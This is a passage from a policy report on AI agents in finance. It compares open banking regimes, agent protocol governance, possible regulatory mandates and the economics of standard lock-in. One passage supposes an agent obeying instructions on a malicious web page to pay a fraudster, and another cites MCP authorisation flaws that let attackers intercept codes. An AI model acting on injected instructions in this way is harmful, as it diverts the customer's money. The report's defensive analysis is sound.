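Aggregators may not carry out transactions. Payments go through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a shared system that the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs. UPI handled more than 20 billion payments in August 2025, most of them through apps from outside companies such as PhonePe and Google Pay. Each app needs NPCI's approval and a bank to connect it to UPI.

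In October 2025 NPCI, OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay announced a pilot that let people shop and pay through ChatGPT. The online grocer BigBasket was one of the first merchants to take part. The pilot used a UPI feature that reserves money in the customer's account for a particular merchant. The customer approves the reservation once, and the merchant can then charge several purchases to it.

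Suppose a customer reserves ₹2,000 for a grocer, and an agent places orders of ₹1,200 and ₹600. A third order of ₹400 would fail because only ₹200 remains. If the agent followed instructions on a malicious web page to send the money to a fraudster, that payment would also fail, because the money is reserved for the grocer. The agent could still buy the wrong rice or pay too much for it. The arrangement resembles an AP2 budget with one permitted payee, but the customer's bank enforces the limit, so the shop doesn't have to decide whether to trust an agent company's signature.

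The announcement described how the pilot would work but gave no figures on errors, fraud or refunds. It is evidence that an existing payment system can accept agents with few changes, but it does not show that customers are safe when the system does so.

The savings agent would need an aggregator to read the accounts and UPI to move the money, so an investigator would have to match one more set of records.

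India has also shown that a regulator can remove a large company without cutting off its customers. In January 2024 the Reserve Bank ordered Paytm Payments Bank to stop taking deposits after persistent compliance failures. Paytm's payment app relied on that bank. The Reserve Bank extended its deadline to 15 March, and on 14 March NPCI approved the app to operate through four other banks. Customers could keep paying with the app while Paytm Payments Bank wound down its services. This took about six weeks, which would be too long if an agent were emptying accounts.

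### American access by contract

In the United States, the move away from screen scraping began with private contracts that large banks signed from about 2017 with data aggregators such as Plaid. The aggregators then switched from using customers' passwords to using APIs. Banks and technology companies also formed the standards body FDX, whose API served more than 100 million customer connections by 2025, with a person who used several apps counted several times. Even so, Rigby and Sharma list a lack of standardisation among the obstacles to wider use.

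In 2010, Congress required financial firms to give customers their data under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau finished its rule in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other firms, which would have to share 24 months of transactions. Banks could not charge for this access.

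Under the rule, companies receiving the data could also use it only as far as was reasonably necessary for the service the customer had requested, and each consent would last at most a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*. But these companies did not need a licence, so the CFPB would have had no list of approved companies from which to remove one that broke the rule. Instead, a company would certify that it would follow the rule, and a bank could refuse it access over specific security risks.

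The rule would not have given agents a right to start payments either. It covered account details that another firm could use to request money through the banking system, but not instructions telling the bank to send it. JPMorgan could therefore have kept its ban on outside agents moving money through client accounts.

Banks sued as soon as the rule came out. In May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, told the court that it considered its own rule unlawful, according to Open Banking Tracker's *Section 1033*. In July it changed course and said it would rewrite the rule. On 29 October 2025 the court suspended the compliance dates, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page, and barred the bureau from enforcing the rule during the rewrite. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

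The bureau considered a quick interim rule but dropped the idea in January 2026 in favour of a full public consultation, according to CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026). By August it had sent a proposal to the White House for review without making the contents public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Once published, the proposal would still have to go through public comment before it could replace the 2024 rule.

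The rewrite could greatly affect agents because the CFPB has asked who counts as a customer's "representative". One option is to include only those who owe the customer a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the customer's interests first. An agent operator that took commission from a savings bank might then have to change its business to qualify. A narrow definition could also shut out ordinary budgeting apps.

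### The price of a request

In 2025, without waiting for a new rule, JPMorgan told financial technology companies that it would charge them each time they accessed a customer's data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Consumer Regulator Weighs Allowing Banks to Charge Data Fees* (2025). By November it had signed new contracts with the aggregators that made more than 95% of the data requests it received.

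The bank had a fair argument about cost. It said aggregators had made almost 1.9 billion requests in June 2025, and that customers had prompted only 13% of them. Apps made the rest in the background. But a bank that sets the price of requests can also make a competitor's service unprofitable.

Agents make this dispute harder to settle because much of their work is monitoring accounts in the background. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, the CFPB was reportedly considering fees that start after a number of free requests. Suppose a bank allows 100 free requests a month and charges one cent for each additional one. A budgeting app that refreshes one account twice a day would make about 60 requests a month and pay nothing, while an agent that checks three accounts every hour would make 2,160 and pay $20.60.

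The operator could check less often, which would protect the customer's privacy and probably do little harm to their savings. Or it could go back to using the customer's password and pay nothing. A monthly price per customer would make that less tempting, though frequent users would then cost the bank more than they paid.

Without an enforceable rule, the main form of oversight is the contract between a bank and an aggregator. The bank can demand security checks, limit what the aggregator does and cut off its access. These controls can be strong, but they differ from bank to bank.

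### More fintech companies, but not necessarily better oversight

The broadest evidence on open banking policies comes from *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues, 2024), which found that 49 of the 168 countries it studied had adopted them. The paper compared venture capital investment in financial technology companies before and after adoption, using countries without such a policy as a comparison group. Investment rose by about 50% on average after adoption.

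The comparison is meant to remove growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose deals rise from 20 to 36 a year in a country that adopts a policy, and from 20 to 24 in similar countries that don't. Deals grow by 80% in the first country, but the 20% growth elsewhere suggests that the policy caused only part of the increase. The policy's estimated effect is the increase from 24 to 36, or 50%.

The result is good evidence that open banking is associated with new investment, and fairly good evidence that the policies contributed to it. But in the study, people's attitudes to sharing data helped predict which countries adopted the policies, and such attitudes could also attract investors. Some governments introduced instant payments or new licences at around the same time, which may also have drawn investment. The average combines strict legal duties with looser policies, so it can't show whether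 Brazil's design works better than Australia's.

The venture capital figures also don't show whether supervision improved. They measure how many companies investors want to back, not whether those companies misuse data or whether a regulator catches them. More entry could even make supervision harder. A regulator with enough staff to inspect 20 firms a year can cover 20% of a market of 100 firms, but only about 13% if the market grows to 150 and the staff doesn't grow. As in Britain and the EU, a fair test of oversight would also need a baseline from before the policy.

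### Six systems side by side

The usage figures below count different things in different years, so they do not rank the six systems.

| Jurisdiction | Who must open access | Who sets the standard | Payments included? | Who admits third parties | Use | Power to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Providers of payment accounts | Open Banking Limited, for the nine largest banks | Yes | FCA | About 17 million users | FCA can restrict or cancel a licence |
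| European Union | Providers of payment accounts | Industry groups, within EU rules | Yes | National authorities | No reliable total | National authorities can withdraw a licence |
| Australia | Banks, energy retailers and larger non-bank lenders | Data Standards Body | Not yet; no actions designated by May 2026 | ACCC | Over 1.3 million users in July 2026 | ACCC can suspend a company or deactivate one app |
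| Brazil | Large institutions, and any firm that receives data | Industry body under central bank direction | Yes, through Pix | Central bank | 62 million active consents in January 2025 | Central bank can withdraw a licence or suspend a firm from Pix |
| India | Regulated firms that receive data through aggregators | A central bank subsidiary for data; NPCI for payments | Yes, separately through UPI | Reserve Bank for aggregators; NPCI for payment apps | About 112 million people with linked accounts in September 2025 | Reserve Bank can cancel an aggregator's licence; NPCI can remove a payment app |
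| United States | Nobody, while the court order stands | FDX, by industry agreement | No right to start payments | Each bank, by contract | Over 100 million FDX connections in 2025 | Each bank can end access; there is no federal open banking licence to revoke |

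## Voluntary agent protocols and the ways to mandate a standard

No law required companies to adopt MCP. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and companies built servers for it because their customers were starting to use agents. If banks and shops keep building these servers voluntarily, regulators may not need to order anyone to provide an interface. However, regulators would then depend on protocols that other people write and can change.

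### Who can change a protocol

Technology and payment companies wrote the main agent protocols and have since passed several of them to industry bodies. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that was announced in December 2025 with founding contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google's A2A, which lets agents communicate with each other, joined the same body in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

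The foundation's board sets its overall direction, but a group of engineers decides what goes into the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Suppose the FCA wanted every MCP request to include an authorisation identifier, so that investigators could match a bank's log to an agent operator's. An FCA engineer could submit a formal proposal, like any other contributor. A working group might develop it, and someone would have to build a working version before it became final. Under MCP's rules, the FCA would have no vote on the proposal. Engineers called Core Maintainers vote on proposals and approve any change that would break existing software, and Lead Maintainers can appoint and remove them.

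These positions belong to individuals, not companies, partly to stop any one company from taking control, but the people who hold them still have employers. For example, Clare Liguori, who became a Core Maintainer in April 2026, is a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

Google has given AP2, its protocol for signed authorisations, to the FIDO Alliance. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles purchases between agents and businesses. Visa and Mastercard write the rules for their own agent payment schemes and can enforce them through their contracts with card-issuing banks and the firms that process shops' payments.

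Reliable figures on use are scarce. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only five of 22 AI firms use A2A.

| Protocol | Who can change it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Its Core and Lead Maintainers | More than 10,000 public servers in December 2025, by Anthropic's count |
| A2A | Its technical steering committee | Five of 22 AI firms in November 2026 |
| AP2 | FIDO Alliance working groups | Security researchers looking for a complete public deployment in 2026 found none |
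| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, its founding maintainers | Launched with a checkout feature in ChatGPT in September 2025 |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | Each card network | Still pilots in July 2026, according to Mills |

### Why popularity is a poor measure

MCP spread much faster than open banking, partly because it lacks the checks that an overseer would want. It had 10,000 public servers about a year after its launch, while British open banking took two years to reach a million users and has just over 100 outside firms with live services after almost nine years. These figures count different things, and a hobbyist can publish an MCP server in an afternoon, while a British open banking provider needs a licence, a certificate and a registration with each bank before it can serve anyone.

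Suppose a million agents use one protocol and 2% of them identify a responsible company, while 50,000 agents use another and 90% of them do. An overseer could trace 20,000 agents to a company on the first protocol and 45,000 on the second, although 20 times as many agents use the first.

Membership of a standards body is even weaker evidence, because a bank can help pay for a common agent protocol and still block every agent but its own. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) welcomed JPMorgan Chase and American Express as members in February. In October, when the foundation had 305 members, JPMorgan said it was blocking outside agents from its clients' accounts.

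### Will firms open up without a law?

Mills sets out the argument that firms will adopt agent protocols voluntarily. Banks might build MCP servers because connecting their data to agents makes their own AI products better and their platforms more valuable to customers. Stripe already lets agents create checkout pages and manage subscriptions through MCP, and Square has released servers for its payments and product catalogue. Once enough firms have joined, agents will skip those they cannot reach, and those firms will lose business until they join.

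If this works, it has advantages over a regulatory mandate. Companies can try several designs and drop the bad ones. They also don't have to spend heavily on a scheme that few people use, whereas Australia's banks spent A$1.5 billion on one. UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, argued against introducing extra rules for agents prematurely and wanted regulators to work with industry and focus on specific points of uncertainty.

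The argument is much more convincing for a bank that hopes to gain deposits than for one that might lose them. In the savings errand, a bank paying 4% wants agents to find it, because each one may bring £10,000. The customer's current bank pays almost nothing on that money, and matching the 4% rate to keep it would cost about £400 a year more. That bank therefore has little reason to build a server that helps an agent move the money elsewhere. It might eventually lose customers who want a bank that welcomes agents, but customers who have left £10,000 earning almost nothing are unlikely to switch for that reason.

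Banks have so far followed this pattern. Small banks such as Grasshopper and Up have built read-only servers, while some of the largest American banks block outside agents from moving money. Shops have more to gain than banks do, because agents bring them sales, yet Amazon went to court to block one agent.

Mills replies that a voluntary standard is "only as open as its participants want it to be", so a bank could comply and still reveal very little. Besides their weak audit standards, he finds that MCP and similar protocols lack strong identity guarantees and clear authorisation structures. Where each platform has its own standard, small firms bear disproportionate costs because they must satisfy several, and an agent may be unable to work across several merchants under one authority. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a similar warning about "fragmentation and walled gardens" as AI firms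 and payment systems each develop protocols.

The technical weaknesses may not last. The July 2026 version of MCP tightened authorisation and added a formal way to write extensions (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). A finance extension could carry the operator's licence number and an authorisation identifier. The Linux Foundation has also taken on the Agent Name Service, a project to give agents verifiable identities. But a better protocol wouldn't give a bank any more reason to let deposits leave. The case for a regulatory mandate therefore rests mainly on services that lose money when agents can access them.

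### Four forms of mandate

The loosest mandate would require a result and let each firm choose the method. The FCA already does this through its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA prefers this approach to detailed rules and does not plan extra regulations for AI. Under such a mandate, it could inspect complaints, losses and the results of firms' own tests. If a bank's customers completed 98% of their transfers to other banks in person but only 60% through approved agents, the FCA could ask the bank why. The bank might reply that the agents in the failed transfers had not passed security checks, and the FCA would have to examine the refusals before it could prove a breach.

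Alternatively, a regulator could list a minimum set of functions and let each firm choose its protocol. For the savings errand, a bank might have to:

- show the balance and start a transfer
- check the agent's signed authorisation and refuse one that has expired
- record the agent and authorisation identifiers
- cut off access within a minute of the customer withdrawing permission

The FCA could test these rules with its own agent. The agent could present an expired authorisation, and a bank that paid would have broken the rule. The FCA could also withdraw a permission and time the bank's response. This would make breaches much easier to prove, but nine banks could still build nine incompatible interfaces. PSD2 had roughly this form, so providers needed different software for different banks.

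A regulator can get a common format by approving a standard that industry has written. The suspended American open banking rule took this approach. The CFPB recognised FDX as a standard-setting body in January 2025, and a bank that followed an approved body's standard would have had evidence that it complied with the rule. The regulator could inspect each firm's certification tests and how the standards body makes decisions, such as whether small firms and consumer groups can vote. It could punish a firm that failed the tests. Its main sanction against the body would be to withdraw approval, but this would also hurt every firm that had built its systems around the standard.

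The strictest mandate would name one protocol that everyone must use. Britain's competition order came close when it made the nine largest banks share a standard. Inspectors could run identical automated tests at every bank, and the logs would have a common format. But protocols change. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the July 2026 version of MCP broke with earlier versions by dropping the continuing session between agent and server. A law that named the previous version would have been out of date within weeks, while one that required "the current version" would let MCP's maintainers change every bank's legal duties by a vote.

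Naming a protocol also doesn't determine what a bank must offer through it. MCP standardises how a server describes its tools, but not which tools a bank's server must have. Suppose a bank runs an MCP server that shows balances and cannot make transfers:

| Form of mandate | Is the bank in breach? | What the regulator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Required outcomes | Perhaps | That customers lost out and the bank had no good reason |
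| Minimum functions, including transfers | Yes | That the transfer function is missing |
| Approved industry standard | Only if the standard requires transfers | That the server fails the certification test |
| MCP by name | No | Nothing, because the server complies |

Of these rules, the one with the strictest format requirements does the least to ensure access. Mills's objection to voluntary servers would also apply to compulsory ones. A regulator that wanted both usable access and matching records would need to combine a list of required functions with a common standard.

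An agent mandate would also have to specify who is bound. If only the bank has duties, it can refuse a request that lacks an agent identifier, but nobody can penalise an operator that supplies a false one. Open banking binds both sides, because the provider's licence imposes its own duties. A mandate for agents would need an equivalent for operators.

### The Mills Review's options

Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for how agents are authorised, identified and held accountable. He wants it to build on existing rules instead of creating a new regime, and he offers four ways to develop it:

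- **A trusted agent protocol.** Firms would have to follow it when they build agents, or it could cover agentic finance more broadly.
- **Standards within open finance.** An industry committee, with input from regulators, would write standards for agents that use open finance data and take related actions.
- **An international protocol.** The FCA would work with standard-setters abroad on shared principles.
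- **A protocol for the whole economy.** Several regulators would develop it together, perhaps linking it to the government's "smart data" schemes, which extend the idea of open banking to other industries.

He prefers the open finance route. The FCA already has a roadmap for it, and standards written under it could reach many financial firms across several markets. It would also extend the work beyond payments, which the savings customer's agent needs because it has to compare products before it moves any money.

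The main drawback, which Mills acknowledges, is time. Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026. Even if the FCA meets its end-of-2027 target for the foundations of a first open finance scheme, British customers will have had a general-purpose agent for about 13 months by then. Standards for savings, which are not among the early uses the FCA has named, might take longer.

The recommended route also covers only agents that use open finance data. An agent that works through the customer's browser might never use that data in its official form, in which case the standard would not apply to it.

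Mills allows for pursuing the first two options in sequence or in parallel, which seems better than waiting. The FCA could start with a short protocol for agents that move money, covering the operator's identity, the limits of the authorisation and how to cancel it. The open finance committee could then add product data and other actions. However, if the committee later chose a different format, firms would have to build the same thing twice.

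International work would address firms' complaint to the review that standards need to be interoperable across borders as well as within Britain. It could proceed alongside either domestic option. An economy-wide protocol would suit a customer whose agent handles energy, insurance and savings together. Mills calls it the bolder approach and thinks its benefits could be vast, but concedes that it might exceed the FCA's powers or capacity. The FCA's board and executives will decide which recommendations to take forward.

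### British regulators respond to personal agents

In March 2026, before Mills reported, the FCA said it would consider whether regulation needed to change to support agent payments. Payment Expert (2026) described this as the FCA's most concrete policy commitment on the technology to date. The FCA's public statements since then have mostly explained how current law applies.

On 30 October the Financial Conduct Authority issued a statement on personal agents with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom, its partners in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement describes work under way, explains how existing legal frameworks apply and sets out how the regulators will cooperate as use of agents grows.

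On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor, about what they expect of firms launching these products. The regulators complained that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open", according to *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026). This is a weakness of relying on voluntary contact. Although a company that needs a licence must talk to the regulator before it launches, one that believes it needs none can launch without doing so.

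The FCA addressed that belief on the day Muse launched. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from authorisation, and the FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). An agent might need authorisation for activities such as payment services, credit broking or financial advice. Some products will need it at launch, and others may need it later as they gain functions. The FCA also acknowledges that the legal questions can be harder when a model uses personal context. An agent that explains how savings accounts work is giving information, but it may be close to giving advice if it has access to the customer's salary, debts and plans.

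Albu reports that the FCA expects firms, including banks, to work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist and what the agent is allowed to do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls. The guidance does not provide a common signal that agents could use to answer these questions. One bank might ask for a certificate, another might use software that guesses from mouse movements whether it is dealing with an agent, and a third might refuse all agents.

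Within a week, the FCA published a further document, on good and poor practice, which said agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, but had set no date when it announced the event. So far, Britain mandates outcomes. The FCA has grounds to act against a harmful agent, but banks and operators don't yet have to support any particular agent interface.

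### American standards without an open banking rule

In North America, the most relevant work comes from FDX, whose API already connects banks with outside apps. FDX formed a task force of banks, data aggregators, financial technology companies and others, and published an initial brief with a call for input in April 2026.

The FDX brief separates three things a bank might need to know: which application is acting and who operates it, which model is making its decisions, and which customer it is acting for. Existing methods usually cover at most one of these. The task force is therefore considering much the same gaps as a British regulator would, but from the perspective of companies that exchange data.

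It also raises a problem that a bank's interface cannot solve. A budgeting app may receive a customer's transactions through the API and send them to an outside AI company for analysis. That company has no agreement with the bank and may not appear in any register. FDX suggests that the app could send only what the model needs, such as a merchant code to classify, and withhold the rest. A standard could encourage this design, though the bank would need a way to check whether the app was following it.

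Cancelling access creates a similar difficulty. The bank can stop new data from flowing, but the agent may already have stored summaries and spending patterns drawn from six months of transactions. These are harder to find and delete than a row in a database. An agent mandate would need to define "delete" before a regulator could enforce a deletion requirement.

FDX leaves out who pays for an agent's mistakes, how developers train models and how well an agent performs its tasks. These limits make agreement among competitors more likely, but a bank could adopt everything FDX eventually produces and still refuse agents because liability was unsettled. FDX asks how to make its API more attractive to agent developers than logging in with a customer's password, and suggests that this might work for longer than trying to detect password use.

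The US government has mostly encouraged such work instead of requiring it. NIST's concept paper on agent identity, from February 2026, focuses on agents inside organisations. That same month, the agency launched an initiative to support industry-led agent standards and open protocols. NIST had also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member by October. Companies respect its technical authority, but it is not a regulator and cannot make a bank use a standard.

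### The Digital Markets Act and other sectors

An agent that books travel or buys shoes deals mostly with companies that open banking law doesn't cover. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers some of them. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates for particular services. The Act contains no general duty to admit AI agents.

Several of the Act's duties are still useful to them. A gatekeeper that runs a phone's operating system must give competing services access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features its own services use. If Google's assistant can wake up on a voice command and work inside other apps, a rival developer can claim the same abilities for its own Android assistant. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do for rival AI services under this rule. The Act gives the Commission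 six months to decide.

Customers of a designated platform can also give an outside company continuous, free access to the data they generate there. An agent could use this right to study someone's past purchases on Amazon's marketplace, but not to place an order, because the right covers only data.

The Commission can designate gatekeepers for virtual assistants, among other services, but its first designations, in 2023, included no virtual assistants. If it designated a popular AI assistant, the assistant's owner would take on duties towards rivals and business users. Ordinary banks and shops would still not have to give the assistant access. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined competition in the wider AI agent sector in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026).

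The Digital Markets Act opens access, as open banking does, and lets a gatekeeper take necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system. But unlike open banking, it does not require the company that gains access to hold a licence, and no public register lists such companies. The Act could bring more agents into more services without requiring anyone to tell a regulator who runs them.

Consumer law, by contrast, applies to agent operators in every industry. The CMA (2026) said on the day of Muse's launch that the usual rules cover personal agents. A company must not mislead people about what its agent does or leave out key information, and its terms must be fair. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. It could, for example, act against an operator that hid from users the commissions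 it received from shops. However, consumer law doesn't give the operator a right to access a shop's systems, and it doesn't require the shop to keep matching records.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create smart data schemes in industries other than banking. Their regulations can require companies to share customer and product data, let approved firms act on a customer's behalf, and set up enforcement with fines. An energy scheme could give a licensed agent the right to compare tariffs and switch supplier, on conditions much like open banking's. Ministers would have to write and consult on regulations for each scheme, and Australia's experience suggests that the power to let outside firms act can go unused for years after the law passes.

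Public services have no obvious equivalent. Loosemore points out that nobody senior in the British government had published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens, and he argues that rules written for shopping should not determine how they do so. An agent that buys the wrong shoes can usually return them, but one that enters the wrong income on a benefits claim could leave a family without money or facing a demand for repayment. The department would also need to know whether the claimant or the software had made the mistake.

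## Lock-in and other costs of a mandated standard

If every British bank had to use the same agent protocol, an operator could reach all of them with one piece of software, and investigators could match their records. But once thousands of firms have built around a protocol, it is hard to replace, even if everyone agrees a better one exists. Customers and firms can also become locked in to particular companies, and changing the protocol would not fix that.

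| Locked in to | Who is stuck | Why leaving is costly |
|---|---|---|
| A technical standard | Banks and agent operators | A firm that leaves alone loses contact with those that stay |
| An agent operator | The customer | The operator holds the customer's history, preferences and permissions |
| An intermediary | Banks, operators and their customers | It maintains the connections that many services rely on |
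| The firms on the standards body | Everyone who uses the standard | Those firms can block changes that would help their rivals |

Even with an open protocol, customers remain tied to their operator, because a new agent lacks the history the old one has built up. A new agent could connect to the savings customer's banks on its first day, but it would have no record that £700 has to stay in the current account for the rent. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts, on theoretical grounds and without measurements, that switching becomes harder over the years, and that the difficulty becomes psychological as well as practical when the history includes intimate matters.

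An open protocol also does not give every user a say in how it develops. At the Agentic AI Foundation, which houses MCP, the eight top-tier members each appoint a director, while silver and associate members have no director. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), the foundation's charter caps the top tier at eight, and the same eight companies have filled it since the launch.

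### Why a better protocol can fail

A protocol becomes more useful to each firm as others adopt it. This network effect can keep firms on a protocol even when all of them consider an alternative better.

In a hypothetical market, ten banks use an old agent protocol. Over the protocol's remaining life, each bank gains £10,000 from every other bank that uses it, because agents can bring it customers from those banks. A new protocol with better security would raise that gain to £15,000 for every other bank on the new protocol, but switching would cost each bank £30,000.

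| Other banks that switch | Result for a bank that stays | Result for a bank that switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £90,000 | −£30,000 |
| 3 | £60,000 | £15,000 |
| 5 | £40,000 | £45,000 |
| 9 | £0 | £105,000 |

If all ten banks switch, each ends up £15,000 better off than if all had stayed. But a bank that switches alone turns a gain of £90,000 into a loss of £30,000. Switching pays only if at least five other banks also switch.

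*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) showed that identical firms with complete information would escape this trap. If the banks decide in turn, the tenth will switch if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will switch if the first eight have, and the same reasoning applies back to the first bank, which therefore switches. The trap appears when firms are unsure about one another. A bank that gives each of the others a 50% chance of switching expects 4.5 of them to switch. It would then make £37,500 by switching and £45,000 by staying, so it waits. All ten may wait for the same reason, though all would prefer the new protocol.

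A regulator can remove the uncertainty by setting a date. The managers of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, did something similar on 1 January 1983, when they permanently switched off its original protocol and left only TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. But ARPANET was a small research network funded solely by the US Defense Department, and nobody has that kind of authority over the world's AI agents.

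Setting a date for the switch can also push everyone into a bad choice. If the new protocol raised the gain to only £12,000 per bank, a compulsory switch would leave each bank with £78,000 instead of £90,000. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) call the tendency to keep an old standard too long "excess inertia". They use "excess momentum" for the tendency to switch too readily, which strands those who built around the old standard.

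Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that small or random events can decide the early competition between incompatible networks, after which the market tips into a monopoly that newcomers struggle to enter. They think firms choose incompatibility too often and favour public policies that promote compatibility. This supports regulatory action but doesn't establish which protocol regulators should choose.

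### Choosing too early or too late

Governments have backed the wrong network standard before. In the 1980s the European Community, national telephone administrations and manufacturers including IBM supported OSI, networking standards that international committees were writing. The committees aimed to complete each specification before anyone built it, while the developers of TCP/IP tested working software as they went. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email sent over TCP/IP. Official requirements to use OSI then faded in Europe and North America. One useful part of OSI, the X.509 certificate format, survived, and open banking uses it to identify companies.

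Agent protocols have changed so quickly that a law naming MCP at almost any point since the protocol's launch in November 2024 would have become outdated.

| If a law had fixed MCP in | It would have preserved |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | A protocol with no authorisation method |
| June 2025 | An optional authorisation method that most developers implemented badly |
| May 2026 | Continuing sessions, which the July 2026 version dropped |

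The middle row refers to the method that let any client register itself with a server. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study in which 96.6% of the working MCP servers examined had a flaw in this process. Some of the flaws let attackers intercept authorisation codes.

MCP's developers introduced a different method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes certain start-up commands to a computer's operating system without checking them. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the design assumes that the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers were responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting until its developer added new documents. With about 70,000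 potential servers online by February 2026, such fixes were already hard to coordinate, and waiting risks making them harder.

The web had the same difficulty with encryption. Engineers had standardised HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, by 2000, yet half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017. It became common after a non-profit service offered free certificates, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on federal websites. IPv6, a replacement for the internet's addressing system, dates from 1998 but still reaches only about half of users. Bucknall and colleagues claim that the conditions for this difficulty exist with MCP, but not that MCP already faces it.

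Waiting to mandate a standard is riskier when agents control machines. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) points out that owners cannot replace such equipment every two years as they might a phone, so if a few companies' protocols dominate early, the limits of those protocols could persist for a long time.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that purpose-built rules become outdated faster than general competition law. It cites the EU's Digital Markets Act, which legislators designed before AI assistants became a common way to reach other services. ICLE concedes that competition law may work slowly, and that one firm might already dominate the market by the time a case ended.

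Regulators can standardise in stages. They could require an operator's licence number, an authorisation identifier and an expiry date now, since these would be useful whether or not MCP kept its sessions, and leave the message format to industry for a few more years. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) distinguishes the basic transport of data, where rigid standards may stifle innovation, from the way agents describe and coordinate their work, where loose standards may leave them unable to cooperate. Agents already have a stable transport system in the web, so the open question is how much to standardise above it.

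### The argument that agents can translate

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that agents will weaken lock-in by themselves. A walled garden is a service whose owner makes it hard to use with rival services. Connecting two services used to mean paying programmers to write software for that pair and to repair it whenever either service changed. An agent can read the instructions for both services and write the connecting code itself. If a service has no API, the agent can use the pages made for people. Marro and Torr conclude that owners will no longer be able to keep other software out, so customers will find it easier to leave or to use several services at once.

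Marro and Torr present evidence of what agents can do, but none that these abilities have led customers to switch or prices to fall. On WebArena, which tests agents on research copies of websites, agents' scores rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. Marro and Torr also cite earlier studies in which models matched fields between data formats and wrote working API calls. WebArena's sites don't try to keep agents out, whereas several large American banks do. Marro and Torr acknowledge such defences, including a Cloudflare tool that leads suspected bots through pages of nonsense.

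*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a more limited claim. Agents can take over the labour of switching, such as converting data and running two systems side by side until the new one is stable, and so remove the lock-in that rested on it. Lock-in remains where customers cannot export their history or other parties refuse to move. In the ten-bank example, agents might eliminate the £30,000 switching cost, but a bank would still need four others to move with it.

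Translation is also less useful to an overseer than to a customer. The savings agent might receive a request in one protocol and carry it out through a bank that uses another, or through the bank's website.

| Part of the request | What happens in translation |
|---|---|
| Amount and payee | Usually survive, unless the agent misreads a field |
| Operator's identity | Survives only if the receiving bank has a way to accept and check it; a login page has none |
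| Customer's consent | The wording survives, but the signature may not |
| Audit trail | The translator can log both versions, but the bank's log contains only its own |

A digital signature covers the exact text signed. If the customer's signed authorisation sets a limit of "100.00 GBP" and the bank's format uses pence, an agent can correctly rewrite the limit as "10000", but the signature will no longer match. The agent could attach the original, but then the bank would still need software that understands the first protocol. Or the company that runs the translator could sign the new version, and the bank would have to trust that company's account of what the customer agreed to.

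Marro and Torr accept that agents often work without transparent logs and that a bad translation can silently corrupt data. They propose signed permission documents, software that checks each action against them, and a way to halt or reverse any action they don't permit. They report no test of this system, and they expect the main difficulty will be checking every action quickly without too many false alarms. Banks would also have to recognise the signed documents, which requires at least one shared standard.

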